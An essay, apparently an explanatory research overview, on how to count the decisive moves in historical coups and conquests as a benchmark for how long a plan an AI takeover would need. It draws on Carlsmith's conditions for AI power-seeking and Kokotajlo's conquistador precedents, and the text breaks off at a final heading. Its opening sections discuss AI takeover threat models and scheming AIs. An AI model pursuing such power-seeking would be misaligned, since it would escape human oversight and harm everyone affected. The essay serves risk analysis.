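# Counting the decisive moves in historical seizures of power

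## Why the number of moves matters and what is being counted

A seizure of power is an episode in which a person or group takes, or tries to take, control of a state or territory outside its accepted rules. Examples include military coups, conquests by small expeditions, and sitting leaders unlawfully extending their time in office. Historians mostly describe these episodes as a series of actions, such as soldiers surrounding a palace, officers arresting a president, and an announcer reading a proclamation over the radio. Counting the decisive moves means determining how many of those actions the outcome depended on.

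Most people who want to know the number of decisive moves study the risks of advanced AI. Many of them think a sufficiently capable AI system might one day try to seize power as coup leaders do, which they call a takeover. Whether a given system poses that danger depends partly on how far ahead it would have to plan. No AI has taken over a state, so nobody can measure this directly, and human seizures of power are the natural benchmark. If coups typically took five decisive moves, a system that can carry out only short plans might already be worth worrying about, but if they took two hundred, that system would have to improve much more before it posed the same danger.

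### How far ahead an AI would have to look

In the second essay of the 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what has to be true of an AI before it would seek power in the way that worries people. Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI has to search over plans and choose between them, act on that planning, stick with a plan long enough to carry it out, and come across a plan that involves going rogue. Others concern incentives. Seeking power has to look better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative.

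Length matters because of a condition on the AI's motivation that Carlsmith calls an adequate time horizon. The AI must care about consequences far enough ahead for its bid for power to succeed and for the power to then serve whatever the AI wanted it for. Carlsmith's example is a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but the ten minutes could be up before the help arrived.

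How long an AI's time horizon must be for seeking power to make sense depends on how quickly it could get power and use it. Carlsmith expects that seeking large amounts of power would usually take some patience. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about an unlimited future, though tasks such as growing a company over five years do require longer horizons. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for instance if a system came to understand harmlessness as including keeping harm low in the distant future.

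Carlsmith's earlier *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which no takeover could succeed in under six months. An AI that cares only about the reward it will collect in its current stretch of training then has no reason to join a takeover if that stretch is shorter than six months. It might even gain by informing on other AIs planning one. Carlsmith adds that longer stretches of training weaken this reassurance, and a faster takeover would weaken it just as much.

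The six months there is an assumption rather than an estimate, and other writers have also had to rely on assumptions. *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* (2025) assumes that an AI-caused catastrophe would require at least a year of skilled human labour, or 2,000 hours. It compares this figure with AI "time horizons" in a different sense, the length of task that a system can complete. METR (2026), an organisation that measures these horizons, calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Historical cases seem to offer a more reliable basis for an estimate.

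### The conquistadors as precedents

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) examined three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies took the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan how to control Indian Ocean trade by holding the ocean's strategic ports. He had carried out the plan by 1513, and usually had about a thousand European soldiers to do it with.

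In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo concluded that an AI with a modest advantage might start small and grow, as the conquistadors did. The talk disputed a simple model of takeover in which an AI starts out in one laboratory with hardly any resources, and so needs god-like intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world put together. The conquistadors had no such advantage. Their guns took two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour. On Kokotajlo's account, they had somewhat better technology and somewhat better strategy and diplomacy, much of it learnt from earlier expeditions. Each victory brought in allies for the next battle, and by the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 native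 warriors.

Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests need times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign is better evidence against the objection than those histories, since plague and civil war played no part in it. Kokotajlo answered the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that it could hardly be a coincidence that three such conquerors came from one small region in one period and each overcame a different part of the world.

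This is nearly enough to refute the simple model, because one real counterexample will do, however rare such cases are. But a benchmark also needs the failed attempts. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo could only guess that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something like it, a fate Cortés and Pizarro narrowly avoided.

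Kokotajlo doesn't give a number of moves for any of the three conquests either, in the post or the talk. The number of bullet points in the post reflects little more than how much detail he chose to give each story, so it can't serve as a rough tally. Cortés gets nine, Pizarro seven and Afonso three, and a single line beginning "Long story short" covers Afonso's seven years of campaigning. One point about Cortés has him leave a guard on the emperor, march to the coast, defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him and absorb the survivors into his army.

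Later work uses coups for a similar purpose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover because an established system quickly lost control to a powerful opponent in a way that was hard to prevent or reverse. The comparison concerns the speed of the takeover, not how many steps the Chilean officers had to take or how long they had prepared beforehand.

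### Duration, number of moves and planning distance

How long a seizure of power lasted, how many moves it took, and how far ahead its leaders had planned are easily confused. Here, a move is one action by the side seizing power, and a stated counting rule determines what counts as one action. Planning distance can be measured in months or in steps. When measured in steps, it is called plan length, which is the number of dependent steps in a plan. A dependent step makes sense only if an earlier step has worked.

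Imagine a colonel who commands the garrison of a capital city and wants the president out. The same coup might go in any of these ways, taking one order by the colonel as one move:

| What the colonel does | Duration | Moves | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road to the palace on an impulse, and waits. The president holds out for most of a year and then resigns. | Eleven months | 1 | 1 step |
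| Storms the palace, finds it empty, and spends the night giving orders as reports come in, until a patrol catches the president at the airport. | Nine hours | 30 | 1 step at a time |
| Arrests the president at breakfast, with a plan ready for the ministers, the navy and the embassies. Everybody gives in at once and the plan stays in a drawer. | One hour | 1 | 20 steps |

The number of moves in a historical case doesn't show how far ahead its leaders planned, because they may have planned more moves than they made, or fewer. A colonel who improvises could make thirty moves without ever planning past the next one, while a more careful one could plan twenty and need only the first. Finding thirty decisive moves in a real coup therefore wouldn't show that an AI would need a thirty-step plan.

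Real cases are harder to interpret than invented ones. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with long-term plans that worked, but also with learning important details on the spot and improvising well. Both may be true, to different degrees for different men. Afonso followed a plan that he and the king had agreed at the outset, whereas Cortés set out for an empire he knew only by rumour and can hardly have planned his moves in advance.

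The three quantities also matter for different parts of Carlsmith's list, although Carlsmith doesn't divide them this way. Duration matters for the time horizon. An AI that cares only about the next week has no reason to begin a plan that takes eleven months to produce results, even if the plan needs only one move. Planning distance matters for the ability to search over plans. The number of moves matters mostly for carrying out a plan, because each extra move is another chance to fail. If every move must succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance of success, a five-move plan works about 59% of the time and a fifty-move plan about 0.5% of the time. This calculation underestimates the chances of long sequences, because leaders of real seizures can often recover from a failure. Cortés's men, for example, fled the Aztec capital with heavy losses in 1520 and were attacking it again the next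 year.

The calculation also assumes that moves stay the same size. If we split each of the five moves into ten smaller orders, we count fifty moves, but the coup's chance of success is still 59%, because only its description has changed.

### Unit, window and coder

Any count therefore begins with a choice of unit, which is what the rule treats as one move. The rule's grain is how finely it divides the sequence, from whole campaigns down to single orders. Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *ICBeLLM*, used a language model to extract events from written histories of international crises. They compare history to a coastline, where finer measurement reveals more detail. They see coding an event as partly a judgement about what happened and partly a judgement about how much to summarise. In the original version of their project, human readers could record at most three events per sentence.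 In the automated version, the model can record as many events as the sentence describes, so the same text can yield a different total. Political scientists have long faced this problem. Hermann (1971), in the volume *Comparative Foreign Policy*, examined the discrete event as a possible unit for measuring what states do.

To count as decisive, a move must fit the definition of the unit and also pass a stated test of how much the outcome depended on it.

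The window is the period between an episode's chosen start and end, and only moves within it count. Douglass and colleagues formally define a historical episode as such a window, a set of players, and what those players did within it. The choice of window can matter a great deal. For Peru, a window from Pizarro's arrival to the emperor's capture fits inside 1532, while one that lasts until Spanish dominance was complete runs to 1572, by Kokotajlo's dates.

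A coder is a person or program that reads an account and records what it contains, following written rules called a codebook. Coders work only from documents, and some of what the documents contain is untrue. Douglass and colleagues list five ways in which two coders can disagree about a sentence. They may find different events in it, or different numbers of events. They may agree on the event but disagree about how much detail the text supports, or how much of the detail to discard. Or they may describe the same thing in equivalent words, as when one coder records a threat to act unless the other side gives way and the other coder records a promise not to act if it does. A disagreement over the number of events always changes the count, but a difference in wording need not.

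Decisions about who reads the text and how many readers must agree can change a count by more than half. *What is Escalation?* (2024) draws on the same project's records of 475 crises. Its dataset keeps a detail only if at least two expert coders reported it, or one expert and a language model. Human experts alone yielded 9,358 events, and adding the model raised the total to 15,487, 65% more from the same narratives. The rule presumably explains part of the increase, since a detail that only one expert had noticed could now be kept if the model also reported it.

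### The missing count

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have had several coders independently count the decisive moves in a set of historical seizures of power. The crisis data were produced by a fairly similar method, with several coders working through hundreds of cases, but they cover disputes between states and record most of what the parties thought, said and did, whether or not it affected the outcome.

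Research on negotiation comes closer to the idea of decisiveness. Druckman (2001), in *Turning Points in International Negotiation*, analysed 34 negotiations by what set off each turning point, whether the change of course was abrupt, and whether it led towards or away from escalation. Crump and Druckman, in *Turning points in multilateral trade negotiations on intellectual property*, define a departure as a clear and self-evident change from what went before, in the form of an impactful decision by one or more parties. Many decisive moves in a coup would fit that description. But a departure need not be decisive, because a negotiation can break from its earlier pattern and still reach the outcome it was heading towards.

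Most evidence on how stable a count of decisive moves would be has to come from related work: philosophical analysis of what makes something one action, datasets that record coups without counting the moves inside them, experiments in which people mark where one event ends and the next begins, and the statistics of agreement between coders. Applying any of it to seizures of power is an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

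## What counts as one move

A historian might write that a colonel sent soldiers to the radio station, and a page later that he took the government off the air. A coder has to decide whether the two sentences describe two moves or one. Philosophers have argued about this kind of question since the 1950s, and their answers lead to different counts.

### One action or several

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe concluded that he performs one action, not four, because in these circumstances moving his arm up and down is operating the pump, and operating the pump is poisoning the household.

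Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gives the same answer for an example that dates from 1963. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is at home. According to Davidson, the man has done one thing, which has four descriptions.

In another of Davidson's examples, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she doesn't need to do anything more for the poison to kill him. If the killing were a further action, it would be hard to say what she did to perform it. Davidson concludes that "moving her hand" and "killing the king" name the same event. The second phrase mentions an effect of that event, the king's death, which isn't part of the event itself.

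This doesn't merge everything a person does into one action. Davidson accepts that somebody has to load, raise and aim a gun before hitting a bull's-eye. Those are earlier, preparatory actions, but pulling the trigger and hitting the bull's-eye are one action. The word "by" is a rough guide to the difference. A marksman hits the bull's-eye by pulling the trigger, but doesn't aim the gun by loading it.

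Alvin Goldman has argued since 1970 that such cases involve several actions. Goldman (1994), in *Action and Crime*, relies on the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. In his example, Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing woke Molly, but his putting Dolly to sleep didn't, because Dolly's falling asleep had no effect on Molly. Goldman concludes that playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep must be different actions. Supporters of the single-action view can reply that Ned's putting Dolly to sleep did wake Molly, and that saying so merely sounds odd. The legal philosopher Michael Moore attributes similar oddities to repeated information, but Goldman points out that the piano sentence doesn't repeat any.

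Goldman divides actions finely. A man who has just quarrelled with his wife answers the phone with a loud "hello". His bad mood explains why he said it loudly but not why he said it, so Goldman counts saying hello and saying hello loudly as two actions. Such actions form an "act-tree", with a bodily movement at the root and, above it, the actions the person performs by making that movement.

A third group of philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and Monroe Beardsley, treats the larger action as a whole that has the smaller one as a part. *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* (Pietroski 1998) defends a version of this view, on which Booth's shooting of Lincoln and his pulling of the trigger were distinct events, each with actions and some of their effects as parts. A problem for this view is that if a killing includes the victim's death, a queen who kills the king but dies before he does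 is still killing him after her own death. Davidson's view has the opposite problem, because it implies that the king may die hours after the queen has killed him.

People can describe the same action briefly or extend the description to include its effects. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect in his essay "Action and Responsibility". "He turned the key", "he opened the door", "he startled Smith" and "he killed Smith" might all describe one set of bodily movements. Feinberg wrote of puffing out an action to include an effect, but Davidson objects that only the description gets longer, and sees no clear limit to how much it can cover. The description can also include unintended effects, so an officer who presses a button to call for tea, but fires a torpedo instead, has still sunk the ship it hits.

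### Seizing a radio station

None of these arguments is about coups, but they can be applied to an invented example. At five in the morning, a colonel says "go" into a telephone, ordering a captain to take the radio station. The captain's company takes it, and the government goes off the air. Officers at a loyal air base notice the silence and wake their commander. There are at least five ways to describe what the colonel did: he spoke into a telephone, ordered an attack, seized the station, silenced the government and warned the air base.

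| View | Actions by the colonel | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe and Davidson | 1 | All five descriptions fit his speaking into the telephone. |
| Goldman | At least 5 | Each description picks out a different action. "Ordered an attack in a whisper" would add a sixth. |
| Part-whole | 1 or 5 | Each longer action contains the shorter ones. The count is one if only the outermost matters, and five if the parts count too. |

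Davidson's view gives the lowest count for the colonel, a single action, but that count leaves out his soldiers. Davidson holds that people never do more than move their bodies, so a hundred soldiers who climb out of trucks, cut wires and point rifles perform thousands of actions of their own.

*Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) discusses Anscombe's question of whether several descriptions all fit the same action. It sets aside the separate question of how to divide up everything else that was going on. The philosophical dispute therefore bears on double counting, but it can't settle how many pieces a night of fighting has. Double counting still matters to researchers. Pfeifer quotes Beardsley, who suggested in 1975 that an answer to Anscombe's question might help people who count events in international affairs.

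Coders can avoid double counting without deciding which philosopher is right. Goldman still gets a count of one under his own theory by counting a whole act-tree once. The law needs a method like this, because otherwise a person who threw one punch could be punished for both battery and aggravated battery. A codebook could likewise require coders to record one move when an account describes the colonel as doing one thing by doing another.

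In other cases a count of one seems too low. Goldman discusses a man who kills two people, Jones and Long, with a single shot, and counts two offences. Moore counts one action but says that it was wrong in two ways, as a killing of Jones and as a killing of Long. A colonel whose single order captures both the radio station and the airport raises the same difficulty, and the philosophy doesn't determine whether a historian should count the order or the places taken.

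### Five counting rules

A coder could count one move per decision, per intention, per order, per target taken, or per change of control. These rules can give very different totals even in a simple case.

Suppose a colonel decides over dinner to overthrow the government. At five in the morning he radios one message to four captains, each of whom gives separate orders to three lieutenants. Their companies take over the radio station, the airport, the defence ministry and the telephone exchange, which officers in the plot were already running. A general across the river, who has promised not to interfere, keeps a garrison in its barracks.

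| One move per | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | The colonel's decision at dinner |
| Intention | 1 or 4 | Bringing down the government, with or without the intentions to send the message, move the companies and take the buildings |
| Order | 1 or 13 | The colonel's message, with or without the captains' twelve orders |
| Target taken | 4 | The four buildings |
| Change of control | 3 | The four buildings except the telephone exchange |

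Counting decisions makes careful planners look as if they did very little. A colonel who settles the whole operation in advance makes one decision, while one who improvises makes many. Because the count falls as planning improves, it is a poor measure of how much planning a coup takes. Decisions can also be hard to find in the record, since a leader may make them alone and tell nobody.

Intentions come in series, each serving the next. Anscombe's man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates it to replenish the water, and replenishes the water to poison the household. Anscombe thought one could speak equally well of four intentions or one, the last in the series. The last intention in a coup is nearly always to take power, so counting only last intentions would give a total of one for almost every case. Counting all of them brings back the question of how many descriptions to include. Coders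 would also have to judge what people say about their own intentions, since the man at the pump, for example, might insist that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job.

Orders are easier to identify, but their number depends on how a leader communicates. If the colonel had telephoned the four captains one by one, he would have given four orders instead of one, and the companies would have done the same things. The number also depends on delegation, because a leader who trusts subordinates gives a few broad orders and they give the rest. Davidson notes that if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones hasn't shot Clifford, and people may disagree about whether Jones killed him. Coders could disagree in the same way about whether the colonel seized the radio station or only caused his soldiers to seize it. They would also need a rule for orders that nobody obeyed.

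Subordinates can also exceed their orders. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand in small steps, describes how the United States annexed Florida from Spain in the 1810s. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort there except St Augustine. He had entered Florida under orders to deal with the Seminoles, but clearly saw destroying Spanish power as part of the job. President James Monroe claimed that Jackson had acted on his own. A coder who believed Monroe and counted only orders would leave out the seizure of the forts.

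Counting each captured target as one move is usually easy because narratives name buildings and towns. But a ministry with six buildings might be one target or six, and the rule misses moves that capture nothing, such as blocking a bridge or winning over a general. It also gives easy and hard captures equal weight. Mobile in 1813 and Pensacola in 1818 surrendered to American forces without a fight, yet each would count as much as a town that took a month to storm.

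Counting changes of control depends less on how leaders phrase their orders, and a coder can leave out places that the plotters already held. But places can change hands without any action by the side seizing power. In the summer of 1817, adventurers under the Scotsman Gregor MacGregor took Amelia Island in Florida. After they abandoned it, insurgents under the French corsair Louis-Michel Aury took it in the name of independent Mexico, and that December President Monroe sent troops to drive them out. At most one of these three changes was an American move. The rule also misses successful defence, because nothing changes hands if the colonel's soldiers beat off an attempt to retake the radio station.

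The garrison across the river doesn't appear in any of the five counts, although the coup might have failed if it had marched. Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions, so keeping the soldiers in barracks can be one. Whether it is a move by the colonel's side depends on why the general did it. This general had made a promise to the colonel. Another might have waited only to see who would win, and a third might not have heard about the coup until midday. Even a deliberate omission is hard to count, because it is unclear whether ignoring eleven calls from the president is one omission or eleven. A codebook could count the whole period of inaction as one move, provided there is evidence of an agreement with the plotters. This rule would miss tacit understandings, which may leave no evidence.

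### Salami tactics

People seizing power also choose how to divide up their actions. In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger sections of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". "Salami tactics" now refers to many kinds of gradual advance.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains the idea with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, which isn't quite going in. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades a little deeper each time, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The trick works on governments because their commitments are rarely precise. No country is likely to start a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. An intruder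 can begin with something that small, claim it was a mistake if anybody objects, and go further if nobody does.

*Salami Tactics* analyses each slice as a fait accompli, a change that the other side never agreed to and must either accept or suffer losses to reverse. The slices may follow a plan, or early successes may create opportunities nobody foresaw. The United States annexed the area around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813, sent troops to Amelia Island in 1817, and took the Spanish forts in 1818. Spain gave up all of Florida by treaty in 1819. A coder could reasonably record this as one annexation, or as four seizures and a treaty.

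The size of each move depends partly on what the other side will tolerate, so a leader may need more moves to take the same territory from a strong opponent than from a weak one. Leaders also have a reason to disguise their moves. Presidents Madison and Monroe publicly blamed private adventurers or disobedient officers for incursions that the presidents themselves had encouraged or later exploited. A coder who relied on their public statements would miss some moves.

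A higher count can then mean a better chance of success. Suppose one large grab has a 30% chance of escaping retaliation, while each of ten small ones has a 95% chance, independently of the others. All ten succeed about 60% of the time, so dividing the grab doubles the chance of success, whereas splitting an order on paper would leave it unchanged. The 60% figure is probably too high, because each small grab may make the other side more suspicious. Schelling's example of a failure is Cuba, where the Soviet Union kept adding to its presence until the United States reacted.

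Some pressure is continuous. Schelling points out that a blockade does little on the first day and not much more on the second, and that it causes the final collapse at no clear moment. If the colonel cut off the palace's water and electricity and waited, counting orders would give one move, but counting changes of control would give none until the president walked out.

### Fixing the grain

The codebook could set a minimum size for a move. It might define a move as one order from the leader to a unit of at least a hundred soldiers, and coders would ignore anything smaller. This would stop coders from raising the count just by adding detail, but they would still have to identify where one move ended and the next began, a task that psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

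But the same grain can mean different things in different cases. A hundred soldiers are a tiny part of a modern army, but they were most of Pizarro's 168. If a move had to involve at least a hundred soldiers, he could make only one at a time, and nothing his men did in smaller groups would count. A grain measured in time has a similar flaw. At one move per day, a nine-hour coup has one move, and an eleven-month blockade has more than three hundred. Defining a move by the share of the leader's forces it involves would help with Pizarro, but then sending a hundred soldiers to an airport would count in a small coup and not in a large one.

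A fine grain also requires detailed sources. Nobody could count single orders from Kokotajlo's one-line summary of Afonso's campaign. Coders can apply a coarse grain to almost any account, but they will miss small moves that may have mattered a lot, such as one officer cutting a telephone line. A fixed grain doesn't remove the leader's influence on the count. If it is fine enough to record every slice, a cautious leader gets a higher total than a bold one for the same result. If it is coarser than the slices, the first few go uncounted. The choice of grain can also affect whether any move passes a test of decisiveness, since a leader might have succeeded without any single one of ten slices but not without all ten.

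How finely to divide a seizure of power into moves depends on what the count is for. Courts make a similar choice when they date a killing. Goldman notes that they use the time of the killer's action when the law requires the intent and the act to coincide, but the time of the victim's death when they apply a time limit on prosecution. The colonel's four companies should count as four moves in an estimate of how many things could go wrong, because any of them could fail, but as one step in an estimate of the plan's length, because none has to wait for another.

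## What makes a move decisive

Once a codebook defines what counts as one move, it needs a test of how much the outcome depended on each move. Social scientists often call an event a "critical juncture", but *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* points out that it is hard to tell what causal claim they are making.

Suppose a colonel sends four companies, one after another, to take the radio station, the airport, the army headquarters and the telephone exchange. Any two of these would be enough to bring the government down, and each attack has a 30% chance of working. As it happens, all four work. At the telephone exchange, the last to fall, soldiers smash equipment that nobody can repair or replace. Four plausible tests give four different answers:

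| Test | A move is decisive if | Captures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | the coup would have failed without it | None |
| Sufficient set | it was a necessary part of a set of moves that was enough for success | All four |
| Probability | it raised the chance of success by at least 0.20 | Radio station and airport |
| No return | nobody could undo it | Telephone exchange |

The colonel captured four sites, and any two would have been enough for him to seize power. No single capture passes the but-for test, because he would still have had the other three, but all four pass the sufficient-set test, because each would have been just enough when combined with one other. The chance of success rose from about 0.35 before the first attack to 0.66 when the radio station fell and 1 when the airport fell, so the last two captures did not raise it further. The damage to the telephone exchange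 was permanent, but the colonel had already won by then.

### Overdetermination

Most people who call a move decisive probably have the but-for test in mind. The test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needed, which philosophers call overdetermination. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote changed the result, so none passes the test. If the candidate had won 6–5, all six winning votes would have passed. A count based on this test would therefore include no moves by a colonel who takes twice as many buildings as necessary, but might include several by one who only just succeeds.

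Backups cause the same problem. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Likewise, the capture of a radio station fails the test if a second company was ten minutes behind the first.

The sufficient-set test handles the 11–0 election because any six votes were enough and each vote belongs to some set of six. Lawyers call it the NESS test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) attributes it to the legal scholar Richard Wright and lists attempts to translate it into formal causal models. The test usefully excludes moves that were never needed, such as capturing a bakery, but it admits many others. Filling the trucks with petrol, for example, was also a necessary part of a sufficient set.

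Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the move. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, nothing else has to change, so each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the colonel's coup, two other captures would have to fail before the outcome depended on the radio station, so its capture has a degree of 1/3. If the colonel had needed three of the four places, each capture would have had a degree of 1/2.

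This measure seems to match how people assign responsibility. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it in a game where groups counted triangles, and it predicted participants' judgements better than a simple but-for model did.

Turning the degrees back into a count is harder. They add up to 6 for the narrow election and slightly under 2 for the landslide, and neither total is a number of decisive votes in any ordinary sense. Counting only the moves that meet a cutoff brings back the abrupt verdicts that the measure was meant to avoid. If the cutoff is 1/2, a coup that required three of its four targets has four decisive moves, but one that required only two has none.

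The degrees also depend on the model of the case. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 in a model that records only who threw. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, her degree rises to 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy throws and misses. If we rule that out, it returns to 1/2. A coder would have to make a similar judgement about whether the second company would have taken the radio station or might have got lost on the way.

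The same uncertainty affects the but-for test, because removing a move from history means deciding what would have replaced it. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, discuss two European Court of Justice rulings from 1963 and 1964, which held that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. The later European legal system couldn't have developed without these doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that those years were critical, because the court had a lasting motive to establish the doctrines and a steady supply of cases in which to do it. Those particular rulings may therefore not have been necessary. Similarly, a coup might depend on capturing the radio station but not on the attack at five o'clock, if the soldiers could have tried again at six.

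Capoccia and Kelemen recommend limiting speculation by examining only alternatives that were available at the time and that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected. Coders could apply this rule to coups whose planners left good records.

### Moves that nobody can undo

The no-return test reflects the old idea that there is no going back after a turning point. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, by the economists Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, lists secret decisions behind five attempts by the CIA and its allies to overthrow governments. In August 1952 the head of the CIA approved a coup against President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala, but the agency halted it in October, so the approval fails the test. The secret killing of the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba in January 1961 passes because it could not be undone.

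Irreversibility and importance are different. Shooting a sentry is irreversible but may not affect the coup. The government could in principle retake a captured palace, but the capture may still decide the outcome if nobody tries. Irreversibility works better as an extra condition for a move that has already passed another test.

Irreversibility is usually a matter of degree. Capoccia and Kelemen quote the political scientist James Mahoney, who says that returning to the starting point becomes progressively more difficult after a choice. A codebook could therefore define a move as decisive if the government had no realistic way to reverse it within a day, using the forces it still controlled. This rule works poorly for salami tactics, in which each step may be reversible although all of them together are not.

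### Raising the chance of success

The probability test needs a threshold to separate large contributions from small ones. For example, a coup might begin with a 0.10 chance of success, and its four moves might raise that chance to 0.50, 0.60, 0.95 and then 1.00.

| Move | Chance before | Chance after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
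| D | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Splitting a move into smaller parts can lower the count of decisive moves under the threshold test and raise it under the but-for test. With a threshold of 0.20, moves A and C are decisive. If a coder splits A into three equal parts, each part adds only about 0.13, which leaves C as the only decisive move. Under the but-for test, if the coup needed A, and A needed all three of its parts, the same split replaces one decisive move with three.

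The threshold also puts a ceiling on the count. If the chance never falls, all the rises together can't exceed the distance between the starting chance and 1. The number of decisive moves is then at most

(1 − starting chance) / threshold.

Here that is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, so at most four moves can qualify, however many orders the coup took. If someone applied the test to many coups and found that none had more than four decisive moves, that result might only reflect the choice of threshold.

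The limit on the number of decisive moves disappears if the plotters' chance of success can fall. Suppose a counterattack after move B cuts that chance from 0.60 to 0.20. The plotters then have to raise it again, and each large increase can count as a decisive move. A coup that nearly failed may therefore have more decisive moves than one that went smoothly.

Measuring the rise in percentage points also favours late moves. Suppose a coup needs four equally hard moves, and each one that succeeds doubles the coup's chance of success, from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Only the last two moves raise the chance by 0.20 or more. If the codebook instead counted any move that at least doubled the chance, all four would count, but only move A would count in the coup with moves A to D.

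Coders must also know what baseline to compare a move with. If everybody expects the colonel to give the final order, the chance of success is already high just before he gives it, so the order raises that chance only slightly. If coders instead compare the order with the colonel losing his nerve and going home, it might account for nearly all of the chance of success.

### Where the probabilities could come from

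Capoccia and Kelemen define critical junctures as relatively short periods when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome. To compare junctures, they look at how far each one raised the probability of the outcome, how close it brought that probability to 1, and how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. Their suggested score is

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀).

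P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability after it. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. They think decisions made years ahead that raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can be more critical than decisions made hours ahead that raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. Without the times, the formula gives about 0.33 for the early decisions and 0.05 for the late ones, and including the times widens the gap.

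But they don't want historians to calculate such scores, and they call it problematic to attach precise probabilities to historical explanations. The formula also suits coups badly, because it was built for institutions that develop over years and has no meaningful value when the outcome follows immediately, as when a president surrenders at the palace gate.

Their advice on evidence is more useful for coders. They recommend reconstructing the options leaders had and comparing similar cases in which leaders chose differently. They praise the historian Henry Turner's account of January 1933, the month Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Turner concluded that the outcome depended on roughly a dozen people, that they were free to choose otherwise, and that a military regime was a realistic alternative. This is good evidence that these people's decisions greatly raised the chance of a Nazi regime,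 but it isn't precise enough to show whether the chance rose by 0.30 or 0.50.

A coup's chance of success may depend heavily on how likely officers think it is to succeed. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes coups as coordination games, in which people do best by choosing the same side as everybody else. Officers want to avoid a civil war and avoid being on the losing side, so they back whichever side they expect others to back. Plotters can therefore bring about a coup's success by making it look inevitable.

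This would make a broadcast more important than many armed attacks. Suppose ten garrison commanders will each join a coup only if they expect at least five others to join. Ten private telephone calls might persuade nobody, because no commander knows what the others have been told. A broadcast might win over all ten, because each commander hears it and knows the others are hearing it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh builds on Michael Chwe's work on this shared awareness, known as common knowledge.

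Singh found a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control. The correlation doesn't show how much a broadcast adds, since plotters who are already winning can more easily capture a station and sound confident. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of Singh's account but gives examples of its limits. In July 1944 the German conspirators kept assuring officers that the army was behind the coup, but few believed it once they knew Hitler had survived. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were beginning to lean towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion.

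In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan also got on air, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the rebels' statement lacked credibility because they had a newsreader deliver it and didn't say who was in charge. A coder therefore can't give every captured broadcaster the same rise in probability, because the broadcast might largely decide one coup and have almost no effect on another.

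### Stock prices and secret approvals

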